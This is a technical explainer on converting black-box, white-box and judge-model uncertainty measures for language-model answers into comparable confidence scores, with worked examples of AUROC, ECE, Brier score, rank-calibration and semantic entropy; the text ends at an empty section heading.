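# Converting black-box, white-box and judge-model uncertainty measures into confidence scores for single answers

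## The confidence score of a single answer

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies one answer from a language model. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. Engineers want such scores because language models produce false statements, called hallucinations, in the same assured tone as true ones, and the correct answer isn't available for comparison when a user asks a question.

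### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. One token goes onto the end of the text and the calculation starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, or, in the logarithmic form that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses, a sum:

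$$\log P(t_1, \ldots, t_L) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token and $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

At some of these steps one word is almost certain, while at others many words are about equally likely. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Messi appears often in training text, so "footballer" may receive a high probability and "carpenter" almost none. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities of different professions may be nearly equal, and whichever one the model writes is likely to be false.

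The software still has to pick a token, and how it does so depends on a setting called the sampling temperature, $T$. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at $T = 1$. They become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token each time, so repeated runs should give the same text and can't show whether the model would answer differently on another try. Manakul and colleagues therefore used temperature 0 only for the text they wanted to check, and drew 20 comparison texts at temperature 1.0.

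According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, a model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why its output is so often both fluent and wrong. Models learn grammar and spelling well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since those appear repeatedly in the data.

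Later training could in principle teach a model to reply "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that reply no credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

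Some wrong answers change when a model is asked the same question again, and others stay the same. In an earlier version of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call arbitrary errors like these confabulations and distinguish them from errors that a model repeats consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception. Asking again tends to expose confabulations but does little to expose repeated errors.

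### Scorers and thresholds

A scorer takes an answer and returns a confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) represents it as a function $\hat{s}: \mathcal{Y} \to [0,1]$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs. The function may also take other inputs, such as further answers to the same prompt. The system treats an answer $y$ as a probable hallucination if $\hat{s}(y) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold.

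The system's operator can block a low-scoring answer or send it to a person for review. Bouchard and Chauhan prefer reviewing such answers to spot-checking a random sample, because reviewers then spend their time on the answers most likely to be wrong, and large systems produce too much text for anyone to read it all. They also suggest running a scorer before launch to find which types of question a model handles worst.

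Where to put the threshold depends on what an error costs. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Their scoring rule for benchmarks makes the trade-off exact. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer lose $L$ points (a penalty now, no longer a count of tokens). An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

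$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The system should answer whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5 if the penalty is 1, and this threshold rises to 0.75 if the penalty is 3. The rule works if $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, but a score of 0.75 may not correspond to a 75% chance of being correct. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore choose thresholds by testing them on answers already known to be correct or incorrect, and they expect the best threshold to vary with the scorer and the data.

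### Three families of scorer

Scorers fall into three families according to the evidence they use. The open-source Python library uqlm, which Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *UQLM*, uses the same division.

Black-box scorers use only the text a model returns, so they work with any model, including one behind a commercial interface that returns nothing else. They measure how well the original answer agrees with $m$ further answers, or resamples, that the model gives to the same prompt at a non-zero temperature. This requires $m$ extra generations for every answer, plus the comparisons. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, found five resamples good enough in practice. Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 to make their tests robust and note that fewer will do. The comparisons are often made with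 a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller model that estimates whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Chen and Mueller consider the computation this takes negligible compared with generating the resamples, but Bouchard and Chauhan advise against NLI-based scorers where users need a fast reply.

White-box scorers use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The model computes these anyway, so the basic scorers add only a little arithmetic and no further calls. However, many interfaces do not return token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, could compute white-box scores for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro but not for the version of GPT-3.5 they had. According to the UQLM library's page, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, some white-box scorers also generate several answers and so lose the advantage in speed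 and cost. UQLM calls a scorer white-box if it uses token probabilities, but Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, call such methods "gray-box" and reserve "white-box" for methods that examine a model's internal activations or attention weights.

The third family uses a judge, a language model that receives the question and the proposed answer and assesses whether the answer is correct, without an answer key. The verdict may be a phrase such as "I am not sure" or a number. The judge can be a different model or the one that wrote the answer, in which case Bouchard and Chauhan leave out the earlier conversation. Any model that returns text can technically be used. Each judge requires at least one more call, so the cost depends mostly on the number of judges. A grader, by contrast, is a person, program or model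 that checks answers against an answer key to supply the labels for testing a scorer.

### Where the common scale came from

These kinds of evidence share no natural unit. The average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens, which Manakul and colleagues used as a baseline, starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Their own method, SelfCheckGPT, mostly stayed between 0 and 1, but it scored single sentences and ran in the opposite direction to a confidence score, with 0 for a sentence grounded in valid information and 1 for a hallucinated one. Scoring sentences suited their test material, 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3 with a factuality label on each of 1,908 sentences. In one variant, a language model states whether a resampled passage supports the sentence, and "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Another variant, which uses word-sequence counts, has no upper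 limit.

Later in 2023, Chen and Mueller introduced BSDetector, which came closer to the present form of the confidence score. It gives one score to a whole answer, and a higher score means the answer is more trustworthy. The score already combines black-box and judge-model measures: it is a weighted average of the agreement among resampled answers and the model's verdict on its own answer, with 1 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect. Chen and Mueller left out token probabilities so that the method would work through interfaces that don't provide them.

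Bouchard and Chauhan's 2025 framework covered existing black-box, white-box and judge-model measures. Many already ran from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence, and they changed the formulas of the rest to match. They shifted and shrank cosine similarity, which can be negative. They divided entropy, which grows as answers disagree, by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1. The common range let them apply a single threshold rule to every measure and combine measures in a weighted average. The rescaling did not require knowing which answers were correct.

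### AUROC, ECE and the Brier score

Researchers test a scorer by running it on answers that a grader has already marked. Six invented answers are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Answer | Confidence score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | correct (1) |
| B | 0.8 | correct (1) |
| C | 0.7 | wrong (0) |
| D | 0.6 | correct (1) |
| E | 0.3 | wrong (0) |
| F | 0.2 | wrong (0) |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps answers A to D, three of which are correct, compared with three of all six before filtering. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only A and B, both correct, but also discards D, which is correct too. How well the scorer appears to perform therefore depends on the threshold, which is why, according to Kang and colleagues, researchers generally prefer measures that don't need one.

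The most common of these is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. (Chen and Mueller write "uncertainty score" here, but the definition only makes sense for a confidence score.) Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. Only the pair of D and C is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ordering gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher.

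AUROC measures discrimination, the power to put correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is a separate property: among answers with a score of $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates it with a weather forecast, where rain should follow on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the shortfall. It groups answers with similar scores into bins, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps according to the number of answers in each:

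$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. With two bins that meet at 0.5, answers A to D have an average score of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of zero. Answers E and F average 0.25 and are both wrong, a gap of 0.25. ECE is therefore (4/6 × 0) + (2/6 × 0.25), about 0.083. Three bins of equal width would give 0.217 for exactly the same answers, so an ECE from a handful of answers means little, and even a large test should state its bins.

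The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For the six answers the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.138. Lower is better. More than half of the total comes from answer C, which was wrong with a score of 0.7.

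The three measures can give very different results. Halving every score keeps the answers in the same order but spoils the calibration. A scorer that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here, since half the answers are correct, but it cannot distinguish between answers.

| Scores for the same six answers | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.89 | 0.083 | 0.138 |
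| All halved | 0.89 | 0.208 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

### The 1904 Olympics question

Another invented example provides inputs for all three families of measures. A user asks a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and the model's original answer is "It was Chicago." The correct city is St. Louis.

| Evidence | Data |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the original answer | "It" 0.90; "was" 0.97; "Chicago" 0.64; full stop 0.99 |
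| Five resamples | "It was Chicago." three times; "It was Chicago, Illinois." once; "It was St. Louis." once |
| First judge, replying in words | "I am not sure" |
| Second judge, replying with a number | 85 out of 100 |

The probability of 0.64 for "Chicago" leaves 0.36 for all other tokens at that position, including any that would have started the right answer. The grader has an answer key, which neither judge has, and marks the original answer wrong.

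## What makes two scores comparable

The second judge's score of 85 out of 100 for the Olympics answer becomes 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five resamples match the answer word for word, which gives a score of 0.6. It doesn't follow that the judge provides stronger evidence than the resamples, or that a threshold of 0.7 makes sense for both. Both claims depend on which of at least five meanings of "comparable" is used.

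### Five senses of "comparable"

| Sense | What must hold for two scorers $s$ and $t$ |
|---|---|
| Same range | Both return values from 0 to 1 |
| Same direction | Correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones on both (AUROC above 0.5) |
| Same ordering | $s(a) > s(b)$ exactly when $t(a) > t(b)$, for every pair of answers $a$ and $b$ |
| Same distribution | For every value $v$, the share of answers with $s \le v$ equals the share with $t \le v$, so 0.8 is the same percentile on both |
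| Same probability of being correct | For every value $v$, answers with $s = v$ are correct as often as answers with $t = v$ |

Two sets of scores can match on one of these properties and differ on the next. In the earlier example, answers A to F have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and A, B and D are correct. Subtracting each score from 1 preserves the range but reverses the direction, and AUROC falls from 8/9 to 1/9. Swapping the scores of C and D preserves the direction but changes the ordering. Halving every score preserves the ordering but changes the distribution, so 0.4 becomes the second-highest score, whereas four of the original scores are above 0.4.

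Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to 50 answers from each of two models and 0.4 to another 50 from each. The two models have identical score distributions. But if 45 of the first model's answers at 0.8 are correct and 30 of the second model's are, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 90% chance of being correct for the first model and 60% for the second.

Meeting a later sense on this list doesn't guarantee meeting the earlier ones, though. If two scorers share both an ordering and a distribution on the same answers, they must give identical scores to each answer. Two calibrated scorers agree in the last sense, because 0.8 means 80% correct on both, but they can order the answers quite differently.

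Bouchard and Chauhan's formulas guarantee that scores share the same range. They are also meant to give scores a common direction, although only graded answers can confirm this for a particular model and set of questions. The formulas do not equalise the distributions of scores, which can differ even between two measures taken from one model. For GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated in words.

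The term "calibration" adds to the confusion because papers define it differently. Kang and colleagues define it as mapping raw scores into an interval such as 0 to 1. They include min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest score in a batch and divides by the range of scores, so the top answer scores 1 even if every answer in the batch is wrong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Neither property ensures that a fraction $p$ of the answers scored $p$ are correct.

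### Increasing transformations and AUROC

A function $g$ is strictly increasing if $a > b$ always gives $g(a) > g(b)$. Halving is one example and taking the square root is another. No such function can change AUROC, and the proof needs only the definition. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} h(s_i, s_j)$$

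where $h$ is 1 if $s_i > s_j$, 1/2 if the two are equal and 0 if $s_i < s_j$. Now replace every score $s$ with $g(s)$. If the correct answer of a pair had the higher score, it still does, and the pair still contributes 1. Equal scores stay equal and contribute 1/2. If the correct answer had the lower score, it still has, and the pair contributes 0. Every term of the sum is the same as before, so the total is too.

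Averages, thresholds and ECE depend on the actual values, so rescaling the scores can change the results even when the ranking stays the same. For example, taking the square root of the six scores keeps their order but changes their average.

| | Original scores | Square roots |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Answers above a threshold of 0.5 | A to D | A to E |
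| ECE (two bins) | 0.083 | 0.242 |

An operator who knows the transformation can also apply it to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to its square root, about 0.71, selects A to D again.

The proof requires a strictly increasing function. Rounding the six scores to 0 or 1 never reverses the order of a pair, but it creates ties, which lower AUROC to 0.83. Some scorers produce ties from the start. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked a small model to score its own answers and got only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. Answers with the same score stay tied after any increasing transformation. A score that takes four values therefore still offers only four thresholds after recalibration (*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, 2026).

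### The base-rate scorer

A score of 0.5 for all six answers was perfectly calibrated but had an AUROC of 0.5. The same happens whenever a scorer gives every answer the base rate, such as 0.8 for a model that gets 80% of questions right. A threshold of 0.8 or lower then accepts every answer, and any higher threshold rejects them all.

This calibration also depends on the mix of questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a scorer and a distribution of prompts and answers together, and can fail badly on parts of that distribution. If the model is right on 95% of the easier half of the questions and 65% of the harder half, a score of 0.8 is correct on average but 15 percentage points too low for the easier half and 15 too high for the harder half.

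Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score separates what the base-rate scorer has from what it lacks:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{s}_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability error}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_b$ is the average score in bin $b$, $a_b$ is the accuracy in that bin and $a$ is the overall accuracy. The equation is exact if all scores within a bin are equal. Reliability error measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the bins differs from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Both are zero for the base-rate scorer, so its Brier score is $a(1-a)$, or 0.16 at an accuracy of 80%.

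Alves and Vermeersch applied this decomposition to several scorers, including their own, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and is trained on graded answers.

| Scorer | AUROC | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | about 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Model's score for its own answer | close to chance | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Base rate for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

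On the Brier score alone, all three look about equally good. The classifier has far more resolution, but its poor calibration cancels that advantage. A calibrator fitted on graded answers could correct much of the miscalibration, whereas no increasing transformation could fix the poor ranking of answers by the model's own score. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's own score accepted almost every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were correct, barely more than without a filter. Of the answers the classifier accepted, 95% were correct, and they included 76% of all the correct answers. The results come from a single model with 2 billion parameters, and about 98% of the questions come from one reading-comprehension dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or datasets.

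The general pattern does appear elsewhere. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated in words, agreement among answers and a signal from inside the model. Their ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (The three signals did not cover exactly the same questions.)

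If a score has weak discrimination, using it to filter out errors also discards many valid answers, even if the score is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, about average for the published results it reviews. Using that score to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the valid answers.

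### Uncertainty about a prompt and confidence in an answer

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty, $U(x)$, depends only on the prompt $x$ and describes how much the model's possible answers vary. Confidence, $C(x, y)$, also depends on the answer $y$. A measure of uncertainty alone therefore cannot distinguish between two answers to the same prompt, however well it performs across prompts.

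Their illustration is a prediction in the form of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures uncertainty and is the same whichever value one picks. A measure of confidence in a particular value $y$ is $-|y-\mu|/\sigma$, which falls as $y$ moves away from the mean. For a language model, the corresponding uncertainty is the entropy of its answers,

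$$U(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

and the simplest confidence is the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of the one answer.

In the Olympics example, the original answer and the five resamples make six answers, of which five mean Chicago and one means St. Louis. The entropy over these two meanings, with shares of 5/6 and 1/6, is about 0.45 using natural logarithms. It is calculated for the question as a whole, so "It was Chicago." and "It was St. Louis." both get the same score. A second measure is the share of the other five answers that agree with a given answer, which is 4/5 for a Chicago answer and 0/5 for the St. Louis answer. This measure gives the two different scores, as a confidence measure should, though here the wrong answer gets the higher one.

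Rescaling an uncertainty measure does not make it a confidence score for a single answer. Bouchard and Chauhan's normalised semantic entropy runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more agreement, but they note that it does not distinguish the original answer from the resamples. A correct and a wrong answer to the same prompt would therefore always tie, and the pair would contribute 1/2 to the AUROC sum.

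High uncertainty doesn't always mean that an answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues use the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, since the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a model that alternates between them has high uncertainty even though neither answer is wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters by drawing 20 answers per question from several models and measuring accuracy as they rejected more of the doubtful ones. Confidence measures generally did better at picking out correct individual answers than the corresponding uncertainty measures did at picking out questions with high average accuracy, though the gains were often small. One pair of measures places the answers as points in space according to their similarity, then uses the overall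 spread as uncertainty and each answer's closeness to the centre as confidence. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the area under the accuracy curve was 93.12 out of 100 with the uncertainty measure and 93.21 with the confidence measure. A system that generates one answer per prompt may therefore lose little by using an uncertainty measure, but a system that has to choose among several answers to one prompt can't use it to do so, because it gives them all the same score.

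### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, looked for a test that would work for measures on any scale. Semantic entropy, for example, sometimes exceeded 100 on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to TriviaQA, and ECE has no meaning for such values. They also wanted to avoid dividing answers into correct and wrong where quality is a matter of degree. When they graded answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference, the AUROC ranking of the measures depended on the cut-off for "correct". The answer's negative log-probability ranked last with a cut-off below 0.2 and first with one above 0.8.

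Their test, rank-calibration, asks only that higher uncertainty go with lower quality on average. Let $r(u)$ be the average quality of answers with uncertainty $u$. A measure is rank-calibrated if $r$ falls as $u$ rises, so that the 10% of answers with the lowest uncertainty are also the 10% with the highest expected quality. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two percentiles:

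$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{U}\Big[\,\big|\,P_{U'}\big(r(U') \ge r(U)\big) - P_{U'}\big(U' \le U\big)\big|\,\Big]$$

where $U'$ is the uncertainty of another answer drawn independently. In practice, Huang and colleagues sort the answers into equal-sized bins by uncertainty and compare each bin's rank with its rank by average quality. Suppose four bins, from lowest to highest uncertainty, have an average quality of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The first and last are in the right place. The middle two are each out by one place among three possible ones, a gap of 1/3, so the estimated RCE is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or about 0.17.

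RCE depends only on ranks, so a strictly increasing transformation of the uncertainty measure leaves it unchanged. Huang and colleagues also prove that if answers are either correct or wrong and a measure is rank-calibrated, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence score. That function is $r$, the accuracy at each level of uncertainty. Conversely, any strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence score is a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure. However, the sizes of the two errors are unrelated, since for any pair of values above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

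A scorer can be rank-calibrated and still separate correct answers from wrong ones poorly. A scorer with many different values unrelated to correctness gets an RCE of 1/2. But if every answer has the same score, both probabilities in the formula are 1 and RCE is zero, so the base-rate scorer passes this test too. RCE is also zero for a scorer that divides answers into two equal groups with accuracies of 51% and 49%, although its AUROC is only 0.51. RCE shows whether the order is right on average, and AUROC is still needed to show how well that order separates correct answers from wrong ones.

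### When ranking is enough

There is a good case that users need only a ranking. An operator whose staff can check 200 of the day's 2,000 answers wants the 200 most doubtful, and any strictly increasing transformation of the score selects the same ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) accordingly allows scores to take any real value for ranking outputs and deciding which to reject. Lin and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worth fixing only once a score ranks answers informatively. Even a target such as 95% accuracy doesn't require calibrated scores. Alves and Vermeersch use whatever threshold reaches the target on graded answers.

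A score that only ranks answers is enough for one scorer applied to one model on one kind of question, but not when a single threshold has to serve several models. Suppose one model's correct answers score 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.7, while another's score 0.6 and 0.3. Each model has an AUROC of 1. But a common threshold must be 0.6 or lower to accept the second model's correct answers, and it then accepts all of the first model's wrong ones. If the models contribute equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the AUROC of the pooled answers is 0.75. Matching percentiles doesn't generally solve this, because the top half of a weak model's answers may contain more errors than the top half of a strong one's. For a common threshold to work, a given score must stand for the same probability of being correct in every model.

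Pooling can also make a score look better than it is. Amit and colleagues, who grade the separate parts of long outputs, warn that a high pooled AUROC may come from ranking correct parts of easy outputs above wrong parts of hard ones. The same score may be no use for finding the errors within any single output.

Combining scores by averaging has a similar problem, because the average depends on the spacing of the values. Suppose one answer scores 0.36 and 0.80 on two scorers, and another scores 0.64 and 0.55. The second answer has the higher average, 0.595 against 0.58. Taking the square root of the first scorer's values doesn't change that scorer's AUROC, but it gives the first answer the higher average, 0.70 against 0.675.

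A person who sees one answer with a score of 0.8 can't compare it with the scores of other answers, and will probably read it as an 80% chance that the answer is correct. People do respond to such signals. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in experiments that participants' confidence in three models' answers was generally less well calibrated than the models' own confidence, and that the gap narrowed when the type of explanation matched the model's confidence. If only 60% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, errors are twice as common as the reader expects. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a penalty of 3, where a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, such an answer seems to gain 0.2 points on average but actually loses 0.6.

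## Scores from agreement among repeated answers

An agreement score of 0.8 starts as a fact about repetition, for instance that four of five resamples matched the original answer. Most agreement scorers compare the original answer $y$ with each of its resamples $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ and average the results:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}(y, y_j)$$

The scorers differ in the comparison function, sim, which may check for identical wording, estimate whether two texts contradict each other, or measure how close they are in a numerical representation of meaning. If sim runs from 0 to 1, the average does too. Semantic entropy and the number of semantic sets instead sort all $m+1$ answers into groups with the same meaning and summarise the grouping in one number.

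### Exact match

For exact match rate, sim is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 if they are not:

$$\text{EMR}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y = y_j]$$

Bouchard and Chauhan consider the exact match rate useful for questions with a single closed-form answer, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The Olympics answer scores only 0.60 because "It was Chicago, Illinois." counts as a mismatch, although it names the same city.

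Real outputs show the same weakness. In *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, a demonstration by CVS Health, which develops the UQLM library, GPT-4o answered school mathematics problems at temperature 1, with five resamples for each. On one problem the original answer was "624", and the resamples were "624" four times and "624 pages." once. On another the original answer was 20 dollars, and the resamples were 20 dollars four times and 10 dollars once. The exact match rate is 0.8 in both cases, even though the first set of answers varied only in wording and was right, while the second varied in substance and the original was wrong (the correct number was 5). UQLM lets users supply a function that cleans up each answer before the comparison, which could remove a stray unit like "pages", but this is harder for full sentences.

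### Contradiction and entailment

An NLI model can compare sentences that express the same fact in different words. It reads an ordered pair of texts and returns three probabilities that sum to 1, for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. Non-contradiction probability, which Bouchard and Chauhan took from Chen and Mueller's BSDetector, uses the last of these:

$$\text{NCP}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1 - p_j), \qquad p_j = \frac{\eta(y, y_j) + \eta(y_j, y)}{2}$$

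Here $\eta(a, b)$ is the probability that text $a$ contradicts text $b$. Contradiction ought to be symmetric, but an NLI model's estimate can change with the order of the texts, so the formula averages the estimates for both orders.

Entailment probability has the same form, with the probability of entailment in place of $1 - p_j$. The direction matters more here, because a specific statement entails a general one and the reverse often fails. Suppose the NLI model returns these values for two of the Olympics answers:

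| First text | Second text | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was Chicago, Illinois. | It was Chicago. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| It was Chicago. | It was Chicago, Illinois. | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.785 | 0.175 | 0.04 |

If the contradiction probability is also 0.01 for each of the three identical resamples and 0.93 for "It was St. Louis.", the five values sum to 1.00 and average 0.20, so the non-contradiction probability is 0.80. If the entailment probability is 0.98 for each identical resample and 0.02 for the St. Louis answer, it averages 0.75 across all five.

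Non-contradiction probability and entailment probability diverge when the NLI model judges a pair neutral. The three NLI probabilities sum to 1, so non-contradiction probability equals entailment probability plus neutral probability and is never the lower score. If every resample were "I don't know which city it was", an NLI model would probably classify each pair as neutral. Non-contradiction probability would then be close to 1 and entailment probability close to 0, even though no resample supports Chicago. Entailment probability is therefore safer for a model that sometimes declines to answer, but it can be too strict when one correct answer contains a detail that another omits.

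Semantic density takes a position halfway between them. For each pair it calculates $1 - p_c - \tfrac{1}{2}p_n$, where $p_c$ and $p_n$ are the probabilities of contradiction and neutrality. This equals the average of the entailment and non-contradiction values, or about 0.87 for the pair in the table. The score is then a weighted average over distinct resamples:

$$\text{SD}(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\left(1 - p_c(y,y_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}p_n(y,y_i)\right)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = p(y_i \mid x)^{1/L_i}$$

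where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in $y_i$. Repetitions of the same text count once, and token probabilities supply the weights, so UQLM classes semantic density as a white-box scorer.

NLI models also limit how much text a scorer can compare. By default, UQLM cuts each answer to 2,000 characters before the NLI step, so a contradiction after that point has no effect on the score. According to CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026), this limit is why a January 2026 version let users of UQLM's long-text scorers replace the NLI model with a language model.

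### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as a measure for detecting confabulations. It starts by clustering the original answer and the resamples, putting two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction would be too weak a test. "It was Chicago" entails "It was an American city", but a model that alternates between these two answers does not consistently name Chicago.

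Farquhar and colleagues test entailment in the context of the original question. A short answer may assert nothing by itself. For example, "St. Louis" entails "The 1904 Games took place in St. Louis" only when the question comes before it. Without the question, an NLI model might put answers that agree in different clusters. The clustering function in UQLM accepts the prompt as an optional input, according to CVS Health's *uqlm.nli.cluster.SemanticClusterer*.

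In the discrete form of the measure, the probability of a cluster is simply the share of answers it contains. Semantic entropy and its conversion into a confidence score are

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C), \qquad \text{NSN} = 1 - \frac{\text{SE}}{\log(m+1)}$$

NSN stands for normalised semantic negentropy. Entropy is zero when all answers fall into one cluster, which gives a score of 1. CVS Health's *Normalized Semantic Negentropy* explains that entropy is highest, at $\log(m+1)$, when each of the $m+1$ answers has its own cluster. Dividing by $\log m$ instead of $\log(m+1)$ would allow negative scores. With $m = 5$, for example, six answers in separate clusters would score $1 - \log 6/\log 5$, or about −0.11.

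CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy* gives the divisor as $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of resamples, but its scores fit $\log(m+1)$. In this demonstration, GPT-4.1-mini answered a multiple-choice question with E, then gave E six times and A four times in ten resamples. Counting the original answer, the shares are 7/11 and 4/11, which have an entropy of 0.655. Dividing this by $\log 11$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives the listed score of 0.727, whereas using $\log 10$ would give 0.715.

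A simpler measure counts the clusters. If $N_C$ is the number of clusters among all $m+1$ answers, the semantic sets score is

$$\text{SSC} = \frac{(m+1) - N_C}{m}$$

This score runs from 1 when all the answers share one meaning to 0 when every answer has a different meaning. CVS Health's *Semantic Sets Confidence* uses the expression $(m - N_C)/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the total number of answers and $N_C$ is the number of different meanings. CVS Health previously defined $m$ as the number of resamples, which would give −0.25 if the original answer and five resamples all had different meanings. A release in March 2026 corrected the bounds of the score. The score ignores how many answers share each meaning, so six answers split five to one or three to three both score 0.80.

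### The probability-weighted form

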